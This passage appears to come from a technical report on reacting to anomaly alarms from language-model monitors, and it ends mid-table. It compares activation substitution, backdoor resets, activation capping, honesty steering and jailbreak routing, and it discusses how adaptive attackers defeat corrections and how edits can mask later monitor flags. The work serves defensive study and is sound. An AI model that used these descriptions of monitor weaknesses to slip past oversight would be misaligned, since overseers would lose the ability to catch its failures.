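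The measured loss from substitution was 0.089 with the standard SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, less than half the 0.198 that Luo and colleagues measured with theirs. The two tests used different SAEs and different text, and Delisle and Tan's SAE had been trained on the same kind of text as the test, so it is unclear how much of the GLP's advantage would remain against an SAE fitted closely to the service's traffic. An operator should compare both on the same conversations before adopting the GLP.

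### The computing cost of denoising

The GLP for Llama 8B has 3.4 billion parameters, so running it 19 times takes about 65 billion multiplications, roughly as much computation as generating eight more tokens.

| Substitute for one activation | Multiplications | Compared with one token of Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| PCA with 64 components | 0.5 million | 0.007% |
| SAE with 131,072 features | About 540 million | 7% |
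| GLP, 19 network runs | About 65 billion | 8 times |

The SAE figure is for a decoder that processes only the few active features. If the monitor flags 0.1% of tokens, the GLP adds about 0.8% to the service's computation. If it flags 1%, the GLP adds 8%, and correcting every token would make generation take about nine times as much computation.

The delay is harder to accept because the 19 runs have to happen one after another, and the language model can't continue until they finish. If time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the 26 milliseconds per pass mentioned earlier for a 7-billion-parameter model implies about 13 milliseconds for one GLP run and about 240 for a full correction. At 50 tokens per second, the user would wait as long as it normally takes to generate 12 tokens.

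Ten flagged tokens in a row would add about 2.4 seconds. The service can't correct them all at once, because each activation depends on the earlier corrections. It can correct flagged tokens from different users together, but if the server processes many requests in step, one flagged token could delay them all. The GLP's weights, at two bytes each, also occupy about 7 gigabytes of memory.

A smaller GLP would reduce all of this overhead. On Llama 1B, cutting the GLP from 3.3 billion to 0.5 billion parameters raised the Fréchet distance only from 0.53 to 0.68, although the larger versions also did better in steering tests. Taking fewer steps is riskier, because when Luo and colleagues generated activations from pure noise, the samples covered the range of real activations poorly with fewer than about 20 steps.

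Distillation, which trains a second model to reach a similar result in fewer steps, might reduce the computing time. *DiLaDiff* (2026) applied it to a diffusion model that guides text generation. The distilled model took 5 steps where the original took 200, and its score for resemblance to human text fell from 0.81 to 0.79. Each of the 5 steps ran the network twice, so a similar method for activations would need about ten runs instead of 19. Ten runs would take about 130 milliseconds per flagged token.

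## What happens to outputs when only flagged activations are replaced

Delta LM loss averages over nearly every activation in ordinary text, so it can be small even when the loss is large at the few activations a monitor flags.

### Why the average loss understates the damage

Suppose a monitor flags 0.1% of tokens in ordinary text, and the substitute raises the average loss by 0.051, as the diffusion model did on the base version of Llama 8B. If the loss rose by 5 at each flagged token, those tokens would account for only 0.005 of the average increase. But a rise of 5 makes the correct next token about 148 times less likely, which would reduce a probability of 60% to 0.4%.

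The usual test also gives the model the real text at every step, so a wrong token is never carried into later predictions. When the model generates a response, it continues from its own output, so a mistake can affect the text that follows.

A better test replaces only the activations the monitor flags, on ordinary text held out from the substitute's training data. The operator averages the increase in loss over the flagged tokens and, separately, over the 50 or so tokens after each one. At a flag rate of 0.1%, a million tokens contain about 1,000 flagged positions. The operator can then have the model write full responses from those positions, with and without the substitute, and count how often the answer changes.

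### How SAEs rebuild unfamiliar activations

An SAE may work well only on a narrow range of inputs. One public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small was trained on passages of 128 tokens, although the model can read 1,024. On random web text, the reconstructions were good up to about the training length, and in some layers up to about 200 tokens. Beyond that, the SAEs used far more features, their errors grew sharply, and the model's predictions became worse, with the strongest effects in early layers.

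The effect of replacement on accuracy depended on the text. GPT-2 small answered 26.6% of 1,000 questions correctly on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, and replacing an early layer's activations with sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructions hardly changed this. On a test with 20 sentences of context per question, the model scored 41.9% without replacement and about 0% with the same early-layer replacement. Replacing a later layer's activations instead preserved about two-thirds of the original accuracy. Long passages were out-of-distribution for the SAEs, though not for GPT-2.

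The size of a reconstruction error is also a poor guide to its effect. *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (wesg, 2024) compared each reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. At every layer, the reconstruction changed the model's next-token probabilities about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did. An operator therefore can't make substitution safe just by rejecting reconstructions too far from the original.

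None of these tests replaced only flagged activations. They give reason to expect a higher cost at those tokens but don't measure it.

### A gate and a reset in image classifiers

Yu's InstantForget, the earlier example of threshold calibration, edits only what it flags. It protects image and 3D-shape classifiers against backdoors, so its success rates may not carry over to language models. A backdoored classifier labels normal images correctly but assigns any image containing the attacker's trigger to a target class the attacker chose. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images from other classes that the classifier assigns to the target class.

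In the main experiments, Yu planted backdoors in ResNet-18, a common image classifier, using CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Yu tested four triggers, with three training runs for each. BadNets adds a small patch in a corner, Blended mixes a pattern into the image, SIG adds a wave pattern, and WaNet warps the image slightly.

The defence has a gate and a reset:

1. The gate computes the Mahalanobis score of the activation in the second-to-last layer, using the mean and covariance of 2,000 clean images.
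2. Its threshold flags 10% of clean validation images.
3. The reset changes a flagged activation h to h′ = (1 − β)h + βM, where M is the average activation of clean images outside the target class. Unflagged activations stay as they are.

The reported setting is β = 1, so the reset completely replaces a flagged activation with M. The next table compares this with other edits, averaged over the 12 runs.

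| Edit | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on clean target-class images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.995 | 0.954 | 0.969 |
| Flagged activations set to zero | 0.998 | 0.890 | 0.984 |
| Flagged activations set to the mean of all clean images | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.958 |
| Flagged activations set to the target-class mean | 0.998 | 0.890 | 0.984 |
| Flagged activations set to the non-target mean | 0.071 | 0.892 | 0.847 |
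| Every activation set to the non-target mean | 0.000 | 0.098 | 0.000 |

The gate flagged 92.6% of triggered images and missed 7.4%, which is very close to the remaining attack success rate of 7.1%. When the gate flagged an image, the reset nearly always stopped the attack.

Every flagged image receives the same vector M, so the classifier gives them all the same label. This is why accuracy is about one in ten when every image is reset. For a triggered picture of a ship, the defence prevents the attacker's label but probably doesn't produce the correct label, "ship".

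Moving flagged activations to the mean of all clean images gives them the lowest possible Mahalanobis score, but attack success was still 0.831. The variation between runs is consistent with the attack working in 10 of the 12 runs and failing in two, so the classifier seems to have assigned the overall mean to the target class in most runs. Using the non-target mean avoids this, but requires the operator to know which class the attacker chose. An operator monitoring a language model for unfamiliar activations usually doesn't know this.

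### Why detection and correction are separate

A more obvious repair, called projection, is to find the direction in which the trigger moves activations and remove it. Yu tested projection under favorable conditions, giving it 5,000 pairs of the same image with and without the trigger and searching for the best number of directions and strength for each attack.

| Trigger | Attack success after projection | Average gap | Attack success after the gated reset |
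|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.139 | −0.667 | 0.007 |
| WaNet | 0.683 | +0.108 | 0.277 |
| Blended | 0.888 | +0.444 | 0.000 |
| SIG | 0.941 | +0.754 | 0.000 |

The gap in the third column explains the failures. A classifier gives each class a score and chooses the highest. Let m be the target class's lead over its best rival, δₜ the amount by which projection lowers the target's score, and δₒ the amount by which it raises the best rival's. The prediction changes only if

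m − (δₜ + δₒ) < 0

If the target leads by 6, and projection lowers its score by 3 and raises the best rival's by 1, the target still leads by 2. The projection has removed part of the trigger's effect without changing the answer. Across the 12 runs, the correlation between the average gap and the share of changed predictions was −0.982.

The search found the relevant direction, but it was almost parallel to the weights the classifier uses to recognise the target class, with a cosine similarity of 0.93 to 0.97. The same direction therefore marks both triggered images and genuine members of the target class. A gate based on it would confuse the two, and a correction along it removes evidence the classifier needs to recognise genuine members. Projection lowered target-class accuracy to 0.765 on average and still left attack success at 0.665. LEACE, which removes only what a linear classifier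 could use to recognise the trigger, kept target-class accuracy at 0.996 but left attack success at 0.992.

Yu uses one calculation to decide whether to act and another to decide how to change the activation. The same separation makes sense for language models because a Mahalanobis score measures how unusual an activation is, but the direction that contributes most to the score may carry the meaning of the request.

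### Why an overall average can hide the cost

The reset lowered accuracy by 6.2 percentage points across all clean images and by 12.2 points on the target class. With ten equally common classes, a defence that misclassified every target-class image would lose only about 10 points overall, and its attack success would be zero. Yu reports target-class accuracy to expose such a defence. The loss in accuracy also depends on which class the attacker targets. When the attacker targeted class 3 instead, accuracy on that class fell to 0.726.

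A chat service's average quality can stay high even when replacing flagged activations harms a small group of users. If 1% of the service's responses are in Swahili and the replacement ruins all of them, average quality falls by about 1%, which a general benchmark could easily miss. The operator should report quality separately for flagged responses and for each group that the monitor flags unusually often.

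In the image test, the gate flagged 9.5% of clean images and overall accuracy fell by 6.2 points, so about two-thirds of these false alarms turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The rest were on images that the classifier had already got wrong or whose correct label was the one it gives M. The false-alarm rate was this high because of WaNet, whereas flagging about 3% of clean images was enough to stop every Blended and SIG attack. A 10% false-positive rate would be hard to accept in the hypothetical service, where it would affect 99,900 acceptable responses a day.

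### Where the reset failed

| Case | Triggered inputs flagged | Attack success after the reset |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet on ResNet-18 | 72% | 28% |
| 3D shapes with a trigger spread over all points | 17% | 51% |
| EfficientNet-B0 classifier | 27% | 72% |
| VGG16-BN classifier | 10% | 89% |
| Attacker who trained against the defence | 97% | 99.6% |

On VGG16-BN, the gate flagged triggered images about as often as clean ones. The same settings worked on six of the eight classifier designs and on two sets of medical images. On the medical images, attack success fell to zero, but target-class accuracy was only 0.74 to 0.80.

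The adaptive attacker defeated the correction, not the gate. During training, it pushed triggered activations towards the centre of the clean ones while keeping the target prediction. Because the reset sends every flagged image to one fixed, predictable vector, the attacker only needs the classifier to assign that vector to the target class. The unusually high accuracy on clean target-class images, 0.972, is consistent with this explanation.

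The deployed gate and reset use only clean data, but Yu chose the false-positive rate, the reset strength and the number of clean images using triggered examples. An operator who has never seen the attack would have to guess these settings.

### Limiting one direction in a language model

Replacing a whole activation discards information about the topic, language and grammar along with the anomaly. A smaller edit changes the activation along only one direction. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) use such an edit in *The Assistant Axis* to keep a chat model in its usual role.

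Three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answered 240 questions while playing each of 275 characters, such as a ghost, a pirate or a consultant. The Assistant Axis is a model's average activation in its default role minus its average activation when it fully plays the characters. A model's position on the axis indicates how much it is behaving like its usual self. This position tends to drift when an emotionally vulnerable user confides in the model or when someone presses it to reflect on its own nature.

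Their method, activation capping, keeps the position on the axis within a normal range. The general form of such a limit, for a direction v of length one and a lower limit c, is

h′ = h + max(0, c − v·h) v

If the position v·h is at least c, nothing changes. If it is lower, the edit raises it to exactly c.

In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted away from its default role and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Capping prevented the worst of this. Lu and colleagues report that capping reduces harmful or bizarre responses without degrading capabilities.

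A cap can change activations that an outlier monitor doesn't flag and leave flagged ones unchanged. In the earlier example, two uncorrelated numbers have a mean of (0, 0) and variances of 100 and 1, and the monitor flags squared Mahalanobis distances above 9. Suppose a cap keeps the first number at −5 or higher. It moves the activation (−8, 0) to (−5, 0), although the monitor doesn't flag that activation because its squared distance is only 0.64. The monitor does flag (10, 4), which has a squared distance of 17, but the cap doesn't change it. Similarly, a model can play a pirate with ordinary activations, and an unusual activation may have nothing to do with the model's role.

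The cap changes activations along only one direction, so most of the content is preserved. On ordinary chat responses, all the directions that distinguish the characters together accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations, and the rest presumably includes the subject and the wording. The drawback is that the researchers had to know beforehand which direction mattered.

### Steering only some tokens

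Steering usually adds the same vector to the activations at every token. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) compares this with two methods that edit activations only at tokens on the wrong side of a classifier's boundary. The classifier was trained on honest and dishonest responses to 50 scenarios, so it measures dishonesty rather than unfamiliarity. A second set of tests used compassionate and dismissive responses.

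Let v be the direction that separates the two groups, ρ = v·h a token's position along it, and m the boundary. The selective methods leave a token alone if ρ is at least m. Otherwise they apply one of these edits:

- **Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP):** h′ = h + (s − ρ)v, which moves the token to a fixed position s.
- **Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP):** h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v, which moves it across the boundary by an amount that depends on how far below the boundary it was.

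With m = 0, s = 3 and α = 1, and a uniform shift of 5 for comparison, three tokens end up in these positions:

| Position before | Uniform steering | StTP | StMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| −0.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Uniform steering moves the already honest token far from where it was. StTP moves the borderline token by 3.5, while StMP moves it by 1.

Herbster and colleagues tested the methods on Llama-3.3-70B, which they instructed to conceal a mistake from the user. Another language model graded the responses for honesty and coherence on a scale from 0 to 100.

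| Condition | Honesty, prompt and response edited | Coherence, prompt and response edited | Honesty, response only edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest instructions, no edit | 93 | 95 | – |
| Dishonest instructions, no edit | 24 | 94 | – |
| Uniform steering | 75 | 89 | 38 |
| StTP | 77 | 87 | 42 |
| StMP | 62 | 89 | 42 |

The first two rows repeat the unedited results for comparison. The researchers chose the layer and strength that gave the best scores, so scores might be somewhat lower on new scenarios.

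The main advantage of the selective methods over uniform steering was that they did less harm to the model's other behavior. Uniform steering lowered scores on all three general benchmarks, while StMP preserved them best. In longer conversations, the model repeated itself most under uniform steering. With StMP, it repeated itself about as little as the unedited honest model.

Llama lost general ability when StTP steered it towards honesty. Herbster and colleagues found that neutral text, such as exam questions, fell near or below the honesty boundary, so StTP moved many harmless tokens all the way to s. StMP barely moves a token just below the boundary. An OOD monitor's false alarms often have scores close to the threshold, which is a good argument for making the size of a correction depend on how far the score exceeds it.

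Neither method returns activations to their ordinary range. The best setting for StTP placed s 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest response, measured using the standard deviation of whole-response averages, which vary less than single tokens. The best setting for StMP, α = 4, moved a token from one unit below the boundary to seven units above it. A Mahalanobis monitor could well score the edited activation as more anomalous than the original.

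The original model's honesty direction still worked after fine-tuning. A version of Llama fine-tuned on risky financial advice scored 46.2% on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. Steering it with that direction raised the score to 79.4% with StTP and 74.6% with StMP.

### Separate routes for malicious and harmless anomalies

An unusual prompt may come from an attacker or from someone with an odd but harmless question, and one fixed edit suits only one of them. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroArmor*, send the two kinds of prompt down different routes. The system works as follows:

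1. It writes three safe variants of the prompt, for example a request for a risk analysis of the same topic.
2. It runs the model on the prompt and the variants, and compares their activations at the last token.
3. If the prompt differs too much from its variants, it chooses either a refusal route or a recovery route.
4. The refusal route moves the activation so that the model declines. The recovery route moves it towards a helpful, harmless reading of the request.

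One of its edits has nearly the same form as Yu's reset, but it moves the activation at most about halfway toward the average of safe variants of the same prompt. Using variants of the same prompt keeps the topic, which a single average for all prompts would erase.

The test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct used 2,416 jailbreak prompts and 2,925 harmless ones. An attack counted as successful if the model didn't block the response, even if the response was useless to the attacker.

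| System | Attack success | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 41.56% | 30.26% |
| Detector with logging only | 41.56% | 30.26% |
| Edit without selective triggering | 0.00% | 100.00% |
| Same safety direction for all flagged prompts | 23.48% | 35.29% |
| Full system | 1.57% | 22.05% |

Logging doesn't change the output, so the first two rows have to match. But in a separate comparison, Lin and colleagues list 39.43% and 33.44% for the detector alone and don't explain the difference. Gaps of two or three points between versions therefore deserve little weight, but the drop from 41.56% to 1.57% is far larger. GPT-4, acting as judge, labelled 620 of the original responses to jailbreaks as harmful in practice, compared with 21 after the edits.

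Nearly all the gain on harmless prompts came from OR-Bench-Hard, a set of questions that sound dangerous. The model blocked 48% of these, down from 65%. On a smaller set of 250 safe prompts, the share blocked rose from 3.2% to 4.0%. Since the hard questions made up 45% of the harmless prompts, we can infer little from the 22% figure about a service with ordinary traffic.

The system's scores on three tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming were identical with and without the defence. This is weak evidence that the defence is safe for ordinary users, because the detector never flagged any activations on those tests, so the scores don't show how replacing activations would have affected the answers.

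The routing also depends on more than activations. Keywords such as "malware" influence which safe variants the system writes, and other rules check for disguised requests and escalation over several turns. For multi-turn conversations, the system rewrites the assistant's next turn in safer terms. The result therefore supports the combination of signals and routes, but doesn't show that an activation score alone is enough to choose the route. Attackers who knew about the detector raised the attack success rate from 1.57% to between 8.4% and 15.6%.

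### A new request answered as an ordinary one

Suppose a user invents a version of chess in which the knight moves three squares and then one, and asks which squares it can reach from the corner. The monitor flags an activation because the rule is unusual, and the replacement is closer to an activation for ordinary chess. The model then confidently gives the answer for a normal knight. The request was valid, and the model might have answered it correctly without the replacement.

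In the honesty experiments, an edit overrode a legitimate role. Herbster and colleagues had models play Among Us, a game in which some players have to deceive the rest. Steering the deceivers towards honesty with StTP raised the other side's win rate from 49% to 95%. The researchers count this as a success against deception, which it is for a safety test, but it also made the model a very weak opponent for a user who wanted to play the game.

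To detect this failure, an operator can write pairs of questions with known answers, one unusual and one ordinary, such as the two knight puzzles. The model answers the unusual questions with and without substitution. If 40 of 200 answers become wrong after substitution, and 35 of those would be correct for the ordinary question, the substitute is erasing what was new in the request. The comparison should include only questions that the monitor flags, because the others are not edited.

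### Fluent text that hides the anomaly

An assistant reads a damaged invoice with part of the total missing. Without an edit, the model writes a broken sentence or an impossible number, and the user notices that something is wrong. When ordinary activations replace the flagged ones, the model writes a neat summary with a plausible total that is still wrong, and the user no longer sees a sign of the error.

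Coherence is a poor check on whether replacing flagged activations worked. In the honesty experiments, dishonest and honest answers scored 94 and 95 for coherence, but 24 and 93 for honesty.

Reviewers should therefore grade correctness and fluency separately. If fluency rises after substitution but the share of correct answers stays the same, the edit has made errors harder to see. Another test is to show reviewers wrong answers from both the edited and unedited versions, without saying which is which, and count how many errors they notice. If they noticed 60 of 100 errors in the unedited answers and 25 of 100 in the edited ones, substitution would be harmful even if it corrected a few answers. In the live service, telling users that the system altered part of the computation would restore some of the warning that less fluent answers gave them.

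### Edits that change what later checks see

After a substitution, later tokens use stored results from both the layers above it, which reflect the change, and the layers below it, which do not.

The steering experiments suggest how much the stored information matters. When Herbster and colleagues edited the response but not the prompt, honesty reached only 38 to 42, compared with 62 to 77 when they edited both. The dishonest instructions in the unedited prompt were still affecting the model. A monitor that starts editing at token 212 has the same problem, because the first 211 tokens remain unedited.

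Replacing activations can also disturb a second monitor at a later layer. In the GPT-2 tests, replacing an early layer's activations with reconstructions usually increased the errors of SAEs at later layers, so a monitor that uses reconstruction error there could flag a token because of the first replacement. If each replacement causes r further flags on average, and each of those leads to another replacement, the total number of flags is multiplied by 1/(1 − r), which doubles it when r = 0.5. If r is 1 or more, the monitor can end up replacing activations across most of the response.

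Replacing a flagged activation can also prevent later flags, which is harder to notice than causing extra ones. Suppose the service halts a response after three flags in a row. A bad passage would normally produce five, but the first replacement makes the next few tokens look ordinary, so the count never reaches three. The service then lets the response continue, although it may still be bad.

The operator can detect both effects by running the same stored responses through the model with and without substitution, supplying the same tokens each time. Any difference in the later scores then comes from the edits. The signs of trouble are a higher flag rate after each edit on acceptable responses and fewer alarms on known bad ones. The operator should then also let the model write freely, since an edit can change the words that follow. Thresholds and counting rules calibrated without substitution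 no longer have their stated false-alarm rates once it is switched on, so the operator has to recalibrate them with the edits active.

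## Choosing a mode and moving from logging to action

An action is worth taking if the harm it prevents on true alarms outweighs the damage it does on false ones. Let P be the precision of the alarms, b the harm avoided by acting on a true alarm, and c the cost of acting on a false one. Acting on an alarm then gains, on average,

P·b − (1 − P)·c

This is positive when P > c/(c + b). At the logging example's 4.3% precision, halting is worthwhile only if b is more than about 22 times c.

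Precision is also an estimate. If reviewers find 43 true alarms in a random sample of 1,000, the real precision could be from about 3% to 6%. A cautious operator uses the lower limit, where b has to be 32 times c. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* also subtracts the cost of running the monitor, but it did not measure what reviewing or blocking a response costs. Each operator has to estimate these costs for its own service.

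The rule so far assumes that the action always works. Halting comes close if the service buffers enough text, but a substitute may leave a bad response just as bad. If the action works with probability w, the condition becomes

P > c/(c + w·b)

If a substitute repairs 30% of bad responses (an invented figure), b has to be 74 times c rather than 22 times c. Substitution could make up for this with a lower c, because it doesn't spoil every acceptable answer. But a fluent wrong answer can do more harm than a refusal. If substitution spoils one acceptable answer in five, and each spoiled answer does as much harm as five refusals, the average harm per acceptable answer is the same as for halting.

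### Three services that use the same model

Suppose three services use the same model, and in each one the monitor has the 4.3% precision above. All the costs below are invented.

**A public chat service.** If losing a good answer counts as −1 and preventing a bad one as +5, halting gives a net benefit only when more than 16.7% of alarms are true. At the hypothetical service, 4.3% are true, so halting on every alarm would be equivalent to losing 7,740 good answers a day (450 × 5 − 9,990). The second check in the logging example left 405 true alarms and about 500 false ones, and halting only on those would give a net gain of about 1,525 a day. The service should therefore log every alarm and halt only when the second check confirms it.

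Substitution with a 30% repair rate and the same average cost would also be worthwhile after the second check, but it would gain only about 110. The break-even rule compares an action only with doing nothing, so an operator with several possible actions should also compare their net gains.

A classifier trained to detect instructions for weapons is a better way to prevent them than halting on every OOD alarm. Preventing such instructions may be worth losing thousands of answers, but the 4.3% includes all kinds of bad responses, and very few of them concern weapons.

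In a **medical question-answering tool**, a refusal might do 4 units of harm, because a patient may delay treatment, and preventing a wrong answer might avoid 40. Refusing is justified only if the monitor's precision is at least 9.1%, and it is lower than that. Handing the question to a clinician might do 1 unit of harm through delay and use of staff time. If the clinician corrects 80% of the bad answers, a precision of 3.0% is enough. The margin is thin, since the real precision could be as low as 3%.

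With 10,000 responses a day, the tool would send the clinician about 104 alarms, which would take 8.7 hours to review at five minutes each. Many would concern rare diseases, because an OOD score flags unfamiliar topics. This also makes substitution a poor choice, because it could turn an answer about a rare disease into one about a common disease.

**An agent that can send payments.** The service can pause a payment and ask the user to confirm it. Suppose each pause costs $0.50 of the user's time and a wrong payment costs $200. Even if users catch only a quarter of the wrong payments they are asked about, pausing is worthwhile when more than 1.0% of paused payments are wrong. If only 0.1% of all payments are wrong, asking users to confirm every payment isn't worthwhile.

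Stopping the whole agent disrupts much more harmless work. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) had one agent press another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, such as an access token. A linear probe read the second agent's activations before each output. Raghav trained the probe on labelled leaks, so it didn't produce an OOD score. At a threshold that flagged 5% of calls in harmless control episodes, the probe caught 82% of the leaking calls by Qwen3-32B, and 24% of its flags were real leaks. But stopping at the first flag would have ended 59% of the episodes in which the agent never leaked anything.

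A payment service should also check fixed rules, such as a spending limit, before it relies on any activation score. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such checks of stated operating conditions from OOD monitoring, because data can meet every stated condition and still be unlike the training data. The service should not use substitution, because it could replace an unusual account number with a familiar one and the payment would still look normal.

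| Service and action | c | b | Chance that it works | Precision needed | Pays at 4.3%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, refuse | 1 | 5 | 100% | 16.7% | No |
| Chat, substitute | 1 | 5 | 30% | 40% | No |
| Medical, refuse | 4 | 40 | 100% | 9.1% | No |
| Medical, hand to a clinician | 1 | 40 | 80% | 3.0% | Yes, narrowly |
| Payments, ask for confirmation | $0.50 | $200 | 25% | 1.0% | Yes |

### Separate thresholds for each reaction

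An operator can also react differently to different alarms within one service. In the chat example, suppose a milder substitute repairs 30% of bad responses and spoils only one acceptable answer in 100. If a spoiled answer again costs as much as five refusals, the average cost is 0.05. The gains per alarm are then

- halting: 5P − (1 − P)
- substitution: 1.5P − 0.05(1 − P)

Here P is the estimated probability that this particular response is bad. Substitution starts to pay at 3.2%, and halting becomes the better choice at 21%. This gives four levels:

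| Level | Trigger | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Highest token score in the top 2% of ordinary responses | Save the response and its scores |
| Second check | Highest token score in the top 1% | Hold the text while a stronger model estimates P |
| Substitution | P between 3.2% and 21% | Return to the flagged token and continue with a substitute |
| Halting | P above 21% | Refuse or hand over |

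The last two thresholds apply to the second model's estimate because a higher OOD score doesn't reliably mean a worse response. The second check takes far longer than the time between two layers, so substitution requires the service to regenerate from the flagged token.

Substitution is the best reaction over a range of precisions only because this substitute does so little damage. If its average damage were 1, halting would gain more at every precision. In Yu's image test, the reset spoiled about two-thirds of the clean images it changed, so a real service may have no range in which substitution is best.

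Simpler graded designs already exist. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a probe classifies the clear cases, and inputs that score between two thresholds go to a language model, which takes more compute to run. In an early two-stage version of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a small classifier checked all traffic and passed about 10% to a larger one. That version used 5.4 times less compute than a single large classifier. Switching to a newer large classifier accounted for a threefold saving, so the two-stage split and the other changes saved a further factor of about 1.8.

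### What speaks against a complicated design

Each additional threshold needs its own calibration and its own examples of bad responses. The thresholds also interact, because a substitution can change later scores. Testing three settings for each of four thresholds means 81 combinations, and the best one will probably do worse on new traffic than it did in the search.

More checks don't necessarily add information either. *Agentic Security* (2026), which concerns automated security testing, explains this with likelihood ratios. A check's likelihood ratio is its recall divided by its false-positive rate. Multiplying the odds that a response is bad by this ratio gives the odds after an alarm. In the hypothetical service:

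- The odds start at 1 to 999.
- The first alarm has a ratio of 0.45/0.01 = 45, which raises the odds to 0.045, or a precision of 4.3%.
- A second check that keeps 90% of true alarms and 5% of false ones has a ratio of 18, which raises the odds to 0.81, or a precision of 45%.

If the second check makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, its ratio on these alarms is 1 and precision stays at 4.3%. Asking the same model again with a different prompt can produce nearly the same mistakes.

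Raghav found little benefit from a second detector. A strict threshold that would stop about one harmless episode in 20 caught 10 of 38 leaking episodes. When a text detector reading the same input also had to agree, the number caught fell to 9 at best. The strict threshold was also hard to set in advance. When Raghav chose it on the probe's training episodes, it flagged 29% of new harmless episodes instead of about 5%.

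Raghav still recommends two thresholds for agents, a low one that sends a single call for review and a high one that stops the agent. The reviewer should see different information, such as the drafted message. It makes sense for most services to start with logging and one action, and to add another level only if stored alarms show a clear gain from it.

### A companion with three modes

Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Cognitive Companion*, built a system with several reactions to one alarm. It watches a language model for signs that its reasoning is repeating itself, drifting off the topic or getting stuck. It has three modes:

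- **Whisper** adds guidance to the model's context without telling the user.
- **Surface** alerts a person, who decides what to do.
- **Autonomous** reframes the task without asking anyone.

Surface mode resembles logging with an immediate review. The other two modes change the output through text, not by replacing activations. Khan and Khan used only whisper mode in their experiments, so their results can't show which mode is best.

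One version of the alarm is a linear probe on layer 28 of Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google. The probe is trained to detect degraded reasoning and isn't an OOD score. A language model labelled the 35 training examples, and only 10 showed degraded reasoning.

Khan and Khan tested it on six tasks, with three runs per condition. They report that quality improved by an average of 0.47 standard deviations, but this depends on one task, a puzzle about the liar paradox, where the improvement was 2.04. Without that task, the average is 0.16. On a puzzle about the Ship of Theseus, quality fell by 0.82. The model also graded its own answers. Some runs scored better than the baseline even though the companion never intervened, which suggests that chance or biased grading explains part of the gain. On two smaller models, the guidance did not improve quality.

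Their design always treats a missed problem as worse than an unnecessary intervention. In the chat example, that is reasonable when comparing one error of each kind, but there are about 22 false alarms for every true one, so unnecessary interventions still do more harm in total.

### What is known about comparing the modes

No published study appears to have compared logging, halting and substitution on the same flags. Lin and colleagues compared logging with editing activations, but not with halting on the same flags.

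The nearest comparison is *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a small language model, called a critic, to predict from an agent's steps whether the agent would fail. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the last action and let the agent retry, or added a warning. The next table gives success rates on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of information, after the researchers corrected the critic's overconfidence.

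| Agent's model | No action | Undo and retry | Add a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 68.7% | 66.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 36.7% |

Not intervening worked best for all three models. Better predictions would have brought limited gains, since intervening only on tasks that the agent would otherwise fail raised success by 4 to 8 percentage points. Most of the damage came from interrupting an agent in its first two steps, often when the agent already had the right answer.

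Vasudev and colleagues propose a pilot of about 50 tasks, each run with and without the action. Let p be the failure rate without it, r the share of failures it repairs and d the share of successes it spoils. The success rate rises if

p·r > (1 − p)·d, or p > d/(r + d)

This is the break-even rule with every failure counted as equally bad, applied to all tasks instead of only to alarms. In a pilot on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the action would raise success only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, and in the full test success rose by up to 2.8 points, from 5.8% to 8.6%. But the estimate of d was very rough, because the agent succeeded on only about five of the 50 pilot tasks per run. Three of the 12 ALFWorld results in the paper's table are below the baseline, although Vasudev and colleagues write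 that no intervention lowered success on ALFWorld.

A 50-task pilot would be useless in the hypothetical service because 999 of 1,000 responses are acceptable. Even 50 alarms would include only about two bad responses.

### Running the action in shadow

The first step beyond logging is to determine what the system would do without changing the response the user receives. For halting, the log records the token at which the response would have ended. For substitution, the service sends the user the original response and separately generates an edited one from the flagged token. Generating edited responses for all 10,440 daily alarms increases the number of generated tokens by at most about 1%, and computing the substitutes takes additional processing.

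Reviewers then judge both versions blind, as they would when testing a repair on logged alarms. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) provides three measures of the result. Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is what remains, and availability cost is the useful performance the system loses. If all bad answers are equally harmful, halting after the second check gives a daily safety gain of 405, a residual hazard of 595 and an availability cost of about 500. Safety gain can be negative, for example if substitution creates more bad answers than it repairs.

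Systems that control vehicles can replay whole situations in this way. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes an aircraft system whose monitor prevented every runway exit in the test data. A chat log can't be replayed as fully, because nobody knows what the user would have written after a refusal. Some users would rephrase the request and get a good answer, some would leave, and an attacker would try something else.

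### Applying the action to a random share of alarms

The operator can measure such reactions only by applying the action to real users. It can randomly assign 5% of users to receive the action when an alarm occurs and only log alarms for the rest. Assigning users is better than assigning individual alarms, because one refusal can affect the rest of a conversation. Reviewers then compare the two groups' final outcomes, including whether users eventually got an acceptable answer.

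The required number of alarms depends heavily on precision. Suppose a repair reduces the number of bad responses among alarms by a third, and the operator wants an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level:

| Alarms used | Bad without the repair | Bad with the repair | Alarms needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
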